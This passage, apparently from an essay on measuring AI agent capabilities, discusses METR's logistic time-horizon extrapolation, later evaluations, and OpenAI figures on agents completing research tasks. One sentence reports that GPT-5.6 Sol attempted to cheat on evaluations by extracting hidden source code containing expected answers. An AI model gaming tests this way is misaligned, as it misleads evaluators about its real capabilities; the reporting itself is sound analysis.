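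METR fits a logistic curve to the success rates. If such a curve passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours, it reaches 99% at less than four minutes and 99.9% at about 14 seconds. This extrapolation is rough, and both figures would be smaller if the 50% horizon were longer than 16 hours. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, but it hasn't measured them.

Newer evaluations haven't filled the gap. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, according to its summary (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities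 were also getting harder to measure.

Results from real work are lower still. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what agents can do, because real work is messier than tasks a program can grade. According to OpenAI figures in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs them. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so the rise since March doesn't measure progress on a fixed set of tasks.
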